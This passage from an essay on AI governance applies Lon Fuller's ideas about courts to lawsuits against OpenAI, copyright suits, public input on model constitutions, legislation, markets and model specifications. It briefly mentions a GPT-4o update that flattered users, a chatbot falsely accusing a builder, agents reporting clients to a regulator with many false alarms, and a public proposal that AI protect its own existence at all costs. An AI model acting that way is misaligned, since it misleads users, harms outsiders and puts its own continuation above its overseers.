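Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists claims including negligence, deceptive trade practices and public nuisance, with penalties of up to $10,000 for each violation. On October 14 the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each followed with a suit in their own state courts.

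The eight states rely on consumer protection law. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) summarises their allegations that OpenAI made ChatGPT too agreeable and had it imitate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more, and that the company then misled them about the risks. A state can argue much of this from what the company knew and what it told the public, without first proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death. It can also act for people who would never sue. In these respects, courts are well suited to hearing the cases, because a judge can compare a company's internal warnings with its advertising.

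Remedies are harder to settle one case at a time. The states want money, but they also want courts to order changes in how ChatGPT works. One judge might require more refusals, another a less friendly tone, and a third more reminders to take a break. Like the ten bodies that each adjusted one setting at once, the judges could issue orders that are each sensible but together produce a chatbot that turns away a frightened teenager. OpenAI could offer a different version in each state, but changes made by training one shared model would reach users everywhere. The judges could reduce the problem by setting a maximum rate of dangerous replies and letting OpenAI decide how to stay under it, much as the Dutch court set a total for emissions.

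Some of the states' demands go much further. Xinhua reports that they would restrict the development of self-improving AI models unless someone can show that the models are aligned with human values. An Iowa judge can hear evidence about what OpenAI told Iowans. But the right limit on self-improving AI depends on what other developers and countries do, and on how much people would lose if useful research slowed down. Few of those people could take part in a consumer protection case.

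*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI lists its parental controls and other safeguards, and says it wants policies that apply to the whole industry and "not just one company". Such policies would suit OpenAI, but the argument has some force. If a court restricts only ChatGPT, some users will move to a competitor that may have weaker safeguards. This is a reason to want a statute as well as court rulings, but not to excuse a company that has deceived its customers.

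### Copyright suits over training data

In *Silverman v. OpenAI*, the comedian Sarah Silverman and two other authors said that OpenAI had copied their books without permission to train its models. They cited ChatGPT's accurate summaries of the books as evidence. Solow-Niederman's survey describes similar suits against OpenAI, Meta, Google and Stability AI, and an open letter in which thousands of authors compared their work to meals nobody had paid for. The survey follows the litigation only to January 2024, so it doesn't show how these suits ended.

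American copyright law allows some copying without permission as "fair use". Judges developed this defence before Congress wrote it into the Copyright Act of 1976, and the congressional report on the Act said courts should keep adapting it "on a case-by-case basis". So although copyright comes from a statute, a judge deciding whether AI training is fair use has to make a good deal of law. Authors fear for their livelihoods, and the public gains when people can build new things from old works.

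Two parties can argue about whether a developer copied a particular book, where it got the book, and whether its model repeats passages from it. The answers don't depend on what happened to anyone else's book. But the Copyright Act requires judges to consider how the copying affects the market for the work, and that effect is hard to isolate when the copying is for AI training.

A judge who counts a lost licence fee as harm to an author has partly assumed that AI developers need permission to copy the book, because the ruling can help to create the market for licences. If courts require permission, developers will pay for licences, and an author whose book they copy without one loses a fee. Few will pay if permission isn't required, and the author may then have no fee to lose.

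The harm may also come from many books together. Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 novels, and the model then writes thrillers so cheaply that human novelists lose 5% of their sales. (The numbers are invented.) The model would be about as good if any one of those novels had been left out. A novelist who sues alone therefore can't show that copying one book reduced its sales, although copying all of them did.

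A class action can put the whole loss before the judge. Plaintiffs in many of the early copyright suits sought one, and it can help people with small claims who could not afford a lawyer. But the members still have to divide the money, and whether they do so equally, by the length of their work or by sales would favour different authors. Solow-Niederman, following earlier scholars, treats even a class action as a collection of individual disputes that a court handles together for convenience.

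American authors generally have to register a copyright before they can sue over it, and hardly anyone registers posts on a gardening forum. A class of book authors would leave out the forum writers, as well as the users who would pay more for a chatbot if its developer had to buy licences. The developer will argue for users when their interests match its own, but nobody in the courtroom has a similar reason to argue for the forum writers.

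Settlement avoids some of these problems. The authors and the developer can agree on the same payment for every book without proving that the books contributed equally, because a settlement doesn't need the same justification as a judgment. Licences can also cover future use, which a payment for past copying may not. But a settlement sets no precedent, so other developers can learn from it roughly what a dispute might cost, though not whether training is lawful. A judge has to approve a class action settlement and can consider whether it treats class members fairly, but doesn't normally consider what the forum writers should get, because they are not members.

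### Precedents from a smaller scale

Copyright precedents mostly concern one person or company that copied a limited number of works. Laprise (2025), in *The Perils of Legal Scale-Invariance*, a draft marked as work in progress, warns against assuming that law works the same way at every scale. With AI, greatly increasing the scale of an activity can make it a different kind of activity. Laprise's examples include the attempt to train models on everything people have written and digitised.

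Suppose that, in a case like Ross, a court allowed a company to train a search engine on legal headnotes because the engine only helped lawyers find judgments. A later developer might cite that ruling to defend training on millions of books. Each act of copying could look much like the first, so a judge who compared only the individual acts would miss that the second developer's model might compete with most of the people whose work it used.

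Laprise also criticises the obvious response of making the law bigger and faster through automation or more resources. That could make legal categories more rigid, enforcement harsher and reasoning less attentive to facts. Laprise argues that the common law already has better tools, and uses the scope of precedent as the main example. In the Ross case, a judge could distinguish the earlier ruling because of the number of works copied. It would help if the first court had said how much its decision depended on the system's small size.

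A rule about what one adviser should tell one client may not suit a chatbot that gives the same advice to millions of people. An adviser who is wrong about how to stop taking a medicine endangers one patient, but a chatbot can repeat the mistake in every similar conversation until its developer corrects it.

### How well Fuller's test predicts the difference

By Fuller's test, lawsuits over chatbot injuries and lawsuits over training data both raise some questions that courts handle well and some that they handle badly. It is therefore too simple to expect courts to cope well with the first kind of lawsuit and badly with the second.

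| Question for the court | Suited to a hearing? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Did ChatGPT's advice cause this death? | Yes | The evidence concerns one person |
| Did OpenAI mislead people about the risks? | Yes | A judge can compare what it knew with what it said |
| When must a developer warn the police? | Partly | The duty changes what all users confide |
| Did the developer copy this book? | Yes | Other authors' claims don't affect the answer |
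| What should each contributor to training earn? | No | Each share depends on the others |

The test works better when we apply it to each question separately. It also helps explain why the states' claims about deception look manageable while their demands about self-improving AI do not.

Copyright law offers some evidence against Fuller's view. Judges have long weighed market effects in fair use cases, although every such ruling changes what other people may copy and what they must pay for. The Copyright Act also lets a court award damages for each infringed work, within a range Congress set, without proof of the author's losses. A judge can therefore put a price on past copying without working out what every other contributor deserves. A defender of Fuller could reply that Congress did the difficult part, as it does in tax law. But Congress set that range long before anyone trained a chatbot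 on millions of books, and an award that is reasonable for one book could bankrupt a developer if multiplied by a million.

The chatbot suits are a weaker test of Fuller's view than they may appear. In the three orders from early 2026, judges grouped cases together, let one case continue and had an account locked. They could have issued all three orders whether or not Fuller was right. A ruling on the duty to warn would be a much better test.

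## Settling interdependent conflicts by direction, legislation, markets and negotiation

A court that declines to divide the gains from AI training leaves the conflict for someone else to settle. Fuller recommended managerial direction or contract for such tasks. *Beyond Forms, Functions and Limits* (2013), a study of his work, quotes an essay in which he listed six processes that societies use: legislation, adjudication, administrative direction, mediation, contract and custom. He added that they "tend to shade into one another". For example, legislators make deals, and a developer can ask the public before it sets a rule.

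Fuller's *Collective Bargaining and the Arbitrator* describes a small conflict that shows the difficulty all these processes face. A union and an employer agree that some jobs in a plant pay too little compared with others, and they set aside a sum equal to the cost of a general raise of five cents an hour to correct this. Because the sum is fixed, any money that goes to the welders is unavailable to the electricians. Fuller thought the two sides could seldom settle most of the jobs themselves and send only the few hard ones to an arbitrator, because the union accepts a figure for the welders only in light of what it expects for everyone else. If the rest of the deal fails, the agreed figures lapse and the arbitrator has to set the whole scale from scratch.

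The gains from training have the same structure, with millions of claimants instead of a few dozen jobs. Direction, legislation, markets and negotiation differ in how they change the linked parts and in whose losses they take into account.

### Direction by the developer

An AI developer is well placed to use managerial direction. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a single document that guides the company's training, evaluation and governance, and a process for changing individual parts of it. One team can therefore loosen the rule on drug doses and tighten the age checks on the same day.

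Direction can also be fast. OpenAI took only days to withdraw the update that made GPT-4o flatter users, faster than any court or parliament could have acted. But nobody outside the company had a right to delay the update's release.

Employees take part in these decisions, and users have some influence through their ratings and complaints. The builder whom the chatbot falsely accused of fraud has almost no influence. A football coach also decides alone, but the score shows everyone whether the new line-up works. A developer's nearest equivalents are usage and revenue. These will reveal a chatbot that annoys its subscribers, but not one that ruins the reputations of people who have never used it.

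Direction also covers only the developer's own product. If strict age checks send teenagers to a competitor with no checks, the developer can't correct the result by adjusting its own settings. Direction works best when one organisation controls all the linked points and has some reason to care about outsiders, such as the threat of a lawsuit.

Kenneth Winston, who edited Fuller's essays, connected managerial direction with a tendency towards despotism. Fuller noticed a less obvious danger in labour arbitration, where a permanent umpire who is willing to settle everything becomes "a kind of super-manager". The union and the employer are glad to hand over awkward decisions, and after some years they may no longer be able to make them. Doctors and medical regulators could likewise lose the habit of making such decisions if they let a few developers decide what people hear about medicine.

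### Asking the public

A developer can keep control of the whole arrangement and still ask other people what it should look like. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-documented attempt, an experiment by Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project.

They recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region, and left out people who had never heard of generative AI. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements. Each had to vote on 30 statements before adding any, which reduced repetition and nonsense. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

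The researchers then removed duplicate, hateful, unintelligible and irrelevant statements, leaving 275. They rejected a statement that the AI should report illegal activity as irrelevant because their model could not report anything. An agent that can send emails, like the one that found evidence of expired medicine, can report illegal activity, so a moderator running the exercise today would have to keep that statement.

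To choose among the rest, Huang and colleagues used a measure called group-aware consensus. Software sorted the participants into two groups according to how they voted. A statement's score is the estimated share of the first group who agree with it, multiplied by the share of the second group who do. Suppose the first group contains three-quarters of the participants. (The figures in this example are invented.)

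| | Agree in first group | Agree in second group | Agree overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 99% | 60% | 89% | 0.59 |
| Statement B | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |

The cut-off was 0.723, so B would enter the constitution and A would not, although more people agree with A. This rule protects minorities better than the majority vote that Caputo criticised, but not completely, since B gets in even though one person in seven doesn't support it. The researchers picked the cut-off because it gave them 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, and they wanted the training to work in the same way. Their choice had little to do with how much agreement is enough.

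They trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two documents shared about half of their concepts, but the public's put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. The two models did equally well on tests of language and maths. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, and the improvement on disability was comparatively large. Caputo reads these results as a sign that developers can involve the public without making their models worse, which seems fair for a model of that size and date.

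Contradictory proposals were harder to deal with. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that one participant wanted AI to accept people of all races, ages, religions and sexual orientations, while another wanted no training on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. Someone also proposed that the AI must protect its own existence at all costs. Moderation and the consensus score can remove proposals like this, but He and colleagues object that the process had no proper way to tell a bad-faith proposal from a sincere but unpopular view.

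The score also doesn't show when two popular principles conflict. Nearly everyone may want a chatbot to be as helpful as possible and to respect other people's privacy. Both principles would pass easily, but together they don't settle how the chatbot should answer the tenant who asks about a landlord's conviction. Huang and colleagues admit that they chose each principle independently and left the trade-offs to the model.

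The training method makes those trade-offs rather accidentally. As He and colleagues explain, the model that grades the answers applies one principle at a time, picked at random. If twelve principles favour openness and four favour caution, the grader will presumably apply openness three times as often. Huang and colleagues merged similar statements so that popular ideas wouldn't gain weight through repetition. That was sensible, but whoever decides which statements to merge also decides how much their shared idea counts.

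For an interdependent conflict, it would be better to ask people to choose between packages of policies. One might combine frank answers about drug doses with age checks, and another guarded answers with no checks. The developer would learn little from a vote on frankness alone, because many people's answers depend on whether there are age checks.

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), by economists and computer scientists who study voting, instead treats the choice of a constitution as a multi-winner election, in which voters choose a set of principles together. It notes that Anthropic's exercise offered no formal guarantees about the result. Under a guarantee of proportionality, for example, 40% of voters who share an outlook could expect to choose about 38 of 95 principles, even if the other 60% would outvote them on every one. This is fairer to the 40%, but principles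 chosen by two camps may contradict each other more often.

Later exercises have left the final decision with the developer. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide, who largely agreed with the company's specification. Where they disagreed, OpenAI decided which changes to make and adopted some. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a review of research, concludes that developers have explored such methods but do not seem to have adopted them in any meaningful way.

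In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose giving the public more lasting power over a national AI model, with Denmark as their example. A committee would mark each provision of the model's constitution as settled, contested or underdetermined. A contested provision would keep the minority's wording beside the majority's, with equal standing, and the same people would draft both so that the minority didn't get the worse text. A provision counts as contested only if the disagreement survives informed discussion, belongs to a recognisable group of people, and is about values instead of facts.

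Their computer simulation suggests that such a constitution stays stable even if half of the participating citizens act in bad faith, provided that well-intentioned people hold three-quarters of the committee's seats. That is a demanding condition, and the simulation doesn't show how a country would meet it. The marking scheme also treats each provision separately, but a minority may want frank answers about doses only if there are also age checks. The committee would therefore sometimes need to record a minority's position as a package covering several provisions.

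### Legislation and the political deal

A legislature, unlike a developer, can bind every company at once and change taxes, liability and safety duties in the same law. Its members also answer to people who have never used a chatbot. But a legislature doesn't act on a single plan the way a manager can. *States as Ecologies of Political Enterprises* treats political outcomes, including those of parliaments, as the product of competition among many participants, much like market outcomes.

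Fuller thought majority voting was a poor way to rearrange relations within the group that votes. He was writing about trade unions, where members use a "deal" to make changes that a vote cannot, but the same reasoning applies to a parliament. Suppose 51 members each expect a bill to bring their district a benefit of 1, and 49 each expect a loss of 10. The bill passes, with a total benefit of 51 and a total loss of 490. If the 49 instead offer each of the 51 a benefit of 2 on another bill in return for rejecting this one, and lose just over 2 each by doing so, everybody is better off than if the first bill had passed.

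This brings contract into a legislature and lets members express how much they care as well as which side they are on. Fuller added that whether a deal is innocent depends partly on its subject. Members can reasonably trade over who pays a levy on AI subscriptions, but if they trade away a safety test that protects everyone, people who had no part in the deal bear the consequences.

The European Union's AI Act has already gone through one such revision. The 2024 Act puts special duties on high-risk systems, including those that assess whether people can repay a loan, so the bank with the east-side and west-side applicants would have to comply if it were in Europe. These duties were due to start in August 2026, or a year later for AI built into products such as medical devices. The European Commission proposed a delay, arguing that the technical standards companies needed for compliance were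 not ready. The right starting date therefore depended on another unfinished decision, what the standards should require.

The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the first deadline, and postponed the duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. It also banned apps that use AI to make fake nude pictures of people, and that ban began to apply in December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

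A package of this kind offers something both to companies that wanted more time and to people who wanted faster action against an obvious abuse. Combining the two measures in one law makes it easier for members with different priorities to vote for both, though it doesn't prove that anyone traded one for the other. The losers are harder to see, such as a reliable borrower whom a bank's system wrongly refuses in early 2027. That borrower will lack the Act's protection because the package delayed it by 16 months, and had no part in the talks beyond a vote in an election.

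Lawmakers can also reach agreement by being vague. He et al. note that an ambiguous statute can attract more votes because each side can expect its own reading to win. A law that tells developers to take "reasonable" steps against false accusations may pass easily, but a judge or official will then have to make the trade-off the legislature avoided.

A more basic limit is that a majority may have no stable preference. Suppose a legislature has $90 million to divide among novelists, newspapers and forum writers. A third of the members support each group, and they vote for whichever plan gives their group more.

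| | Novelists | Newspapers | Forum writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | $60m | $30m | $0 |
| Plan 2 | $0 | $60m | $30m |
| Plan 3 | $30m | $0 | $60m |

Plan 2 beats Plan 1 because newspapers and forum writers both gain. Plan 3 beats Plan 2 with votes from supporters of the novelists and forum writers. Plan 1 then beats Plan 3, and the legislature is back where it started. Economists call this a voting cycle. An equal split doesn't end it, because any two groups can agree to take $45 million each and leave the third with nothing.

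In practice, parliaments stop voting at some point because they have rules about which proposals come up and when, and those rules then decide the outcome. If the chair puts Plan 1 against Plan 2 and then the winner against Plan 3, the forum writers come out best. Starting with Plans 2 and 3 favours the novelists. So a legislature can settle how to share the gains from training, but the result may depend as much on the order of the votes as on the merits of the plans. Members can reduce the problem by first agreeing on a principle, such as payment in proportion to use, although their votes on which principle to adopt may also cycle.

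Voting can also leave a group with reasons that don't support its decision, as it did for Ana, Ben and Carla. Kornhauser and Sager (2004) argue that such splits are a problem for any political community that wants to be accountable for reasoned choices. A judge who later tries to work out the legislature's aim may find that no majority shared one.

### What prices coordinate and what they miss

Memory chips are a present-day version of Fuller's aluminium. AI data centres, phones and laptops all need them, so when more chips go to one use, fewer are left for the others until manufacturers build new factories. Demand from AI data centres has made the chips scarce and pushed up the prices of phones and computers.

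When memory costs more, nobody has to work out how everyone should respond. One phone maker fits less of it and another drops a model. Some customers keep their old phones for another year, and chip manufacturers have a reason to expand. Each needs to know only the price and their own circumstances. A phone repair shop, for example, can take on extra staff without learning anything about data centres.

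People can take part in a market only to the extent that they can pay. Suppose the memory in every phone costs $20 more. Someone buying a $1,000 phone will hardly notice, but a family with $150 to spend may no longer be able to afford one. The phone may be their only way to reach a bank or a school, but the price of memory depends on what buyers can spend, not on how much they need it. A data centre operator will therefore outbid the family, even if it uses the chip to generate comic pictures.

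Long contracts also slow the adjustment. Once a developer has reserved next year's chips, a phone maker who would now pay more can't get them unless the developer resells them. A legislature that worries about the family could subsidise cheap phones without regulating the price of memory. This would raise that price slightly for everyone else, but it's much easier than allocating the chips.

The market also doesn't protect people outside the transaction. The builder whom the chatbot falsely accused neither bought nor sold it, so the subscription price doesn't reflect the harm unless a court or a statute makes the developer pay for it.

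### Buying supervision

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed supervising AI through "regulatory markets". A government would decide what results it wants and license private regulators to achieve them, and developers would have to buy supervision from one of those regulators.

The government might set a maximum rate of false accusations. One private regulator might then require developers to check replies against public records, while another might use staff review. Each could look at a developer's whole system and relax one safeguard in return for strengthening another, which a court hearing the builder's case cannot easily do. If one method were cheaper and equally safe, other developers would switch to the regulator that used it.

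Developers may shop for the most lenient regulator, so the government has to measure the results itself and revoke the licences of regulators that miss the target. The market also needs enough developers to work, because a regulator whose only client is one very large company cannot easily refuse it anything. The market settles only how to meet the target. The government still has to make the political decision of how many false accusations to tolerate in exchange for useful answers, and it has to do so before the market opens.

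### Letting communities choose their own models

People who can't agree on how one model should behave could use different models. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Positive Alignment* that users and communities should be able to decide what goals an AI system pursues, under many legitimate centres of oversight instead of one (polycentric governance in Ostrom's sense). One person might want a system that simply follows instructions, and another might want one that encourages long-term goals such as finishing a degree. Laukkonen and colleagues consider such encouragement acceptable guidance if the user has asked for it, but paternalism if the developer has built it in without asking.

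Anthropic's public-input method could supply the different models. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's short summary of the experiment, says developers can use the method to tailor models to the needs of specific communities. Huang and colleagues stress that their constitution reflects American adults and probably wouldn't suit another public.

This approach removes some of the links instead of managing them. A nursing college and a primary school that share a chatbot have to agree on how frankly it discusses drug doses, but they don't have to agree if each has its own. The approach works well when the effects of a choice stay inside the community that made it.

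Letting communities choose their own models doesn't help the builder, who is affected by what every chatbot in town says. It also doesn't help someone who disagrees with their own community's choice, such as a teenager whose school has picked a model that won't discuss contraception. And users don't always choose well for themselves. The small group who tried the flattering version of GPT-4o before its release liked it. A legislature or court probably has to set minimum protections for outsiders and children, and let communities choose freely among the models that meet them.

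### Negotiation

The two museums used a fairly complex procedure to divide Mrs Timken's paintings. Fuller reports that it aimed to meet both museums' needs as fully as possible and to be financially fair. A judge could perhaps have made the division financially fair with the help of valuers, but only the museums knew enough about their own collections to judge what they needed.

Fuller held that in a good settlement each side gives up what it values less in return for what it values more. Suppose a newspaper is negotiating with an AI developer. The newspaper badly wants the chatbot to link to its articles, which would be a small concession for the developer. The developer wants the newspaper's archive from the 1980s, which hardly anyone pays to read. They can trade the links for the archive without either side having to prove a right to what it gets.

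A mediator can help the parties find such exchanges, often by talking to each in private. Fuller thought the mediator should not also decide the case if the talks fail. The newspaper, for example, may admit in private that it would accept half of what it is asking for, and an arbitrator who has heard this will find it hard to ignore when setting the payment.

Fuller also had a reason for trying negotiation before arbitration: in his experience, companies and unions seldom renegotiated an arbitrator's award, even when both could have done better, because an award seems to acquire a moral authority that an ordinary bargain lacks. A mistaken award for the use of news articles could therefore last for years. If the talks fail, the arbitrator can publish a tentative award and ask each side to show what is wrong with it. Fuller warned that a complicated case might need a series of drafts, and that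 people who do well under the first draft will resist any change.

The Hollywood strikes of 2023 produced some of the best-known negotiated rules on AI. Under the Writers Guild of America's agreement with the studios that year, a company can't require a writer to use AI and has to tell writers when material it gives them comes from AI. AI-generated text also doesn't count as source material, so a studio can't generate a rough script and then pay a writer the lower rate for adapting it. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, won rules that require a performer's consent, and generally payment, when a studio creates and uses a digital replica of them.

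The two sides bargained over AI together with pay, staffing and the money from streaming, so they could take account of links that a court would have missed. A studio that gave way on digital replicas could hold firm on something else. But even these experienced writers' and studios' negotiators put off the most interdependent question, which was whether scripts could be used to train AI models. They agreed on no rule, and the guild only reserved its right to argue that such training was unlawful.

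The screenwriters and actors also had bargaining power that most people affected by AI lack. The screenwriters stayed on strike for 148 days and the actors for 118, and the studios could not easily replace them. The forum writers have no union and nothing to withhold, because developers already have their posts. Copyright settlements, similarly, pay only the people who were able to sue. Negotiators can also reach agreements at the expense of people they don't represent. Somebody trying to sell a first script, for example, had no vote on the rules that now govern how studios use AI.

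Software may make it easier to include more people. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested an AI mediator on small groups of people in Britain who disagreed about public policy. Each person wrote down an opinion, and the system drafted statements that it predicted the whole group would support. The participants criticised the draft they liked best, and the system revised it. They preferred the system's statements to those written by human mediators 56% of the time. Groups tended to be less divided afterwards. The successful statements incorporated the minority's criticisms without abandoning the majority's position.

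A preference of 56% is modest, but a system like this can work with many groups at once, which no human mediator can. It could help forum writers find out what they agree on before anyone represents them in talks over training gains. But the participants in the experiment only had to agree on a statement. They lost no money by accepting it and had no reason to exaggerate their demands. We can't tell from this how well an AI would mediate a dispute like the museums', where they had to give up paintings.

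### Choosing among the processes

The choice of method depends mainly on who controls the linked parts of the conflict and whether the people affected can influence the result. Direction is quickest when a single developer controls everything that has to change. If several companies share that control, or if the money has to come from taxpayers, the conflict probably needs a law. Negotiation suits a few organised groups that know their own interests better than any official could. Markets suit very large numbers of people who only need to adjust to a shortage.

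Most of these processes can also make up for a weakness in another. A statute can give the builder a claim against a developer that otherwise directs its own model, and a legislature can learn from a public vote between packages which deals people would accept.

| Process | Choose it when | How it handles the links | Who tends to lose out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction by a developer | One organisation controls all the linked points and speed matters | One team changes several settings together | People who are not customers |
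| Public input | The developer has promised to act on the answers | Well only if people choose between packages | Minorities, and people who were not asked |
| Legislation | The rule has to bind every developer or use public money | Members trade one issue against another | People outside the deal, and whoever doesn't control the agenda |
| Market | The conflict is over a scarce good that people can buy | A change in price leads everyone to adjust | People with little money, and third parties |
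| Regulatory market | Officials can measure the result but don't know the best method | A private regulator adjusts the developer's whole system | The public, if developers can choose a lenient regulator |
| Different models for different communities | The effects stay inside each community | Separation removes many of them | Outsiders, and dissenters within a community |
| Negotiation | The parties are few, organised and able to walk away | The parties exchange packages | Anyone with nothing to withhold |

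## Combining rules with cases and spotting failure

A policy team or legislature that sets the main trade-off in an interdependent conflict will leave many smaller questions open. For example, it can decide how readily AI agents should report their clients' wrongdoing, but it can't foresee every document an agent will read. Someone still has to decide whether one email about expired medicine was enough evidence to justify a report. Questions like this can often be settled case by case, so a developer can use both methods on the same conflict.

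### Dividing the conflict over reporting

Suppose the developer and the drug regulator set the rule on reporting and a limit on false alarms. The agent must first report wrongdoing to a senior person at the client who had no part in it. It may contact the regulator only if lives are in danger and that person does nothing. At most one in five of its reports to the regulator may be false alarms.

That limit is stricter than it sounds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that agents read 100,000 documents, of which 1,000 show this kind of danger, and correctly report 400. The limit then allows 100 false alarms among the 99,000 clean documents, or about one in a thousand. In the tests described earlier, Gemma-3-12B reported roughly one clean document in eleven. To choose between a limit of one in five and one in fifty, the rule-makers need to know how clients would react and how many reports the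 regulator can investigate, and they can't learn either from the drug company's case.

A panel can then work out what the rules mean, such as whether a mislabelled vitamin endangers lives or whether a manager who replies "noted" has done anything. A question belongs with the panel if the opposite answer would not force other answers to change. For example, deciding that the vitamin is harmless would not affect the ruling on the manager. But if the limit on false alarms moves from one in five to one in two, clients may hide more documents, and the rule-makers have to reconsider everything else.

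The panel also needs a way to report problems to the rule-makers. For example, several cases might show managers deleting the evidence as soon as the agent warns them. Dropping the warning would protect the evidence, but more false alarms would reach the regulator, so the panel should report the pattern and leave any change to the rule-makers.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic fix in advance

The largest developers already mix rules and cases. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) compares the company's specification to a written constitution, which can't anticipate every case and so needs something like case law.

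OpenAI sets a fairly small number of hard rules that neither users nor the businesses deploying its models can override. Most are prohibitions, such as a ban on helping someone make a bomb. A larger set of defaults applies until somebody asks for something else. For example, a user can ask the model to make fun of them, because the policy against abuse is a default. Some defaults are harder to override than others. The model can infer a preferred tone from the conversation, but it should depart from truthfulness only when explicitly instructed to.

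On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most rules are still defaults. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company wants its models to use judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, but it limits that judgment. For example, if a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it, but it must not treat its guess about what they would want on reflection as their decision.

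Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged. One exception is that users can now override the principle that agents should control the side effects of their actions. This is reasonable when the side effects affect the user's own files, but less so when they affect somebody like the builder, who has no say in what the user permits.

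Anthropic leaves more to judgment. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026) reports that the company's first constitution, from 2023, was basically a list of principles, which its models had trouble applying to new situations. The January 2026 version explains the reasons behind the principles and keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as the one on helping to make biological weapons. It is still more definite than a general call for good character. Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, points to its ranked priorities, its examples and its distinction between strong and weak duties.

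The choice between these approaches affects how hard it is to prove a complaint. The builder could easily show that a developer broke a rule against unsourced accusations, but would find it much harder to show that a model used poor judgment. But a model with good judgment might avoid a damaging accusation that no rule covered.

### Worked examples and revisions

OpenAI's specification also contains worked examples, which resemble small precedents. They usually pair a request with a good reply and a bad one. In one example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The good reply provides the plan, and the bad one starts by asking the user to justify the business ethically. OpenAI says it prefers a few examples close to an important boundary.

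Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a review of an earlier version, made a similar criticism. Under the reason model of precedent, easy examples teach little because the winning reason has hardly any opposing reasons to outrank. If a user announces a plan to overdose and asks for a lethal dose, reviewers learn nothing from the refusal about how to handle the nurse's request.

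OpenAI lists confusing edge cases, public criticism and new products among its reasons for revising its written rules. Its *Model Release Notes* describe several revisions. In September 2025 the company added principles for agents that act in the world. In October it extended the section on self-harm to delusions and mania, and told its models not to encourage users to rely on them emotionally. In December it added principles for users under 18, and in August 2026 it clarified how models should relate to teenagers.

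The notes describe the new text but not the conversations that led to it. A judge who reads a precedent can see the facts of the case and work out how broadly the ruling was meant to apply. He and colleagues similarly point out that training principles lack the record of debates and drafts that helps courts interpret a statute. A developer could fix this fairly easily by publishing an anonymized summary of the case behind each change.

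A revision also takes time to affect behaviour. OpenAI usually writes the specification up to three months ahead of its models' behaviour, and admits that the models don't yet fully follow it. Outsiders can check some of this by testing the models, but GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* finds significant gaps in the evidence.

### Rewriting rules until readers agree

Before sending a vague principle to a panel, a developer can try to write it more clearly. A study by He and colleagues tested how much this helps, using 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's 2023 constitution and 5,000 real chatbot conversations from the WildChat collection.

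Five open models first judged whether the reply in each conversation complied with a rule. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations tested. For a rule about desiring only humanity's benefit, the models disagreed in more than 85%.

One remedy was to tell every model to interpret the rule the same way. He and his colleagues wrote 12 such instructions based on methods that judges use, such as reading a rule narrowly or according to its purpose. On the five rules that caused the most disagreement, the models were at or near their least consistent when they had no instruction. But which instructions helped depended on the rule. Many helped with a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the one about humanity's benefit.

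The other remedy was to rewrite the rule. For this, He and colleagues used a single model as the judge and gave it each of the 12 instructions in turn, so that it acted as 12 interpreters. A smaller model proposed new wordings, and the researchers looked for those that produced the least disagreement. They measured this by entropy, which is 0 when all interpreters agree and 1 when they split evenly between yes and no.

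| Subject of the rule | Original wording | Best rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Torture and cruelty | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, reputation and property | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought and expression | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Long-term risks to humanity | 0.337 | 0.016 |

If one interpreter out of 12 dissents, the entropy is about 0.41. The original rule on overall threats therefore caused as much disagreement as one interpreter dissenting in every conversation. After the rewrite, it caused as much as one interpreter dissenting in one of every 12 or 13 conversations.

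These are large improvements, but consistent answers can still be wrong. The original rule on torture required the model to oppose it, while the rewrite only forbids promoting or condoning it. A reply that describes medieval torture without condemning it might break the original rule but would satisfy the rewrite. Most of the seven people who checked the rewrites saw no substantial change in meaning in the ones in the table, but He and colleagues warn that their method doesn't guarantee the result the rule-maker intended.

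A clear rule can also be a bad one. If a developer forbade its chatbot from ever mentioning a private person's criminal record, the 12 interpreters would probably agree on how to apply the rule in every case, but the tenant would never get an answer. The experiment also didn't test how rules interact, because the interpreters applied each rule alone.

### Making principles collide

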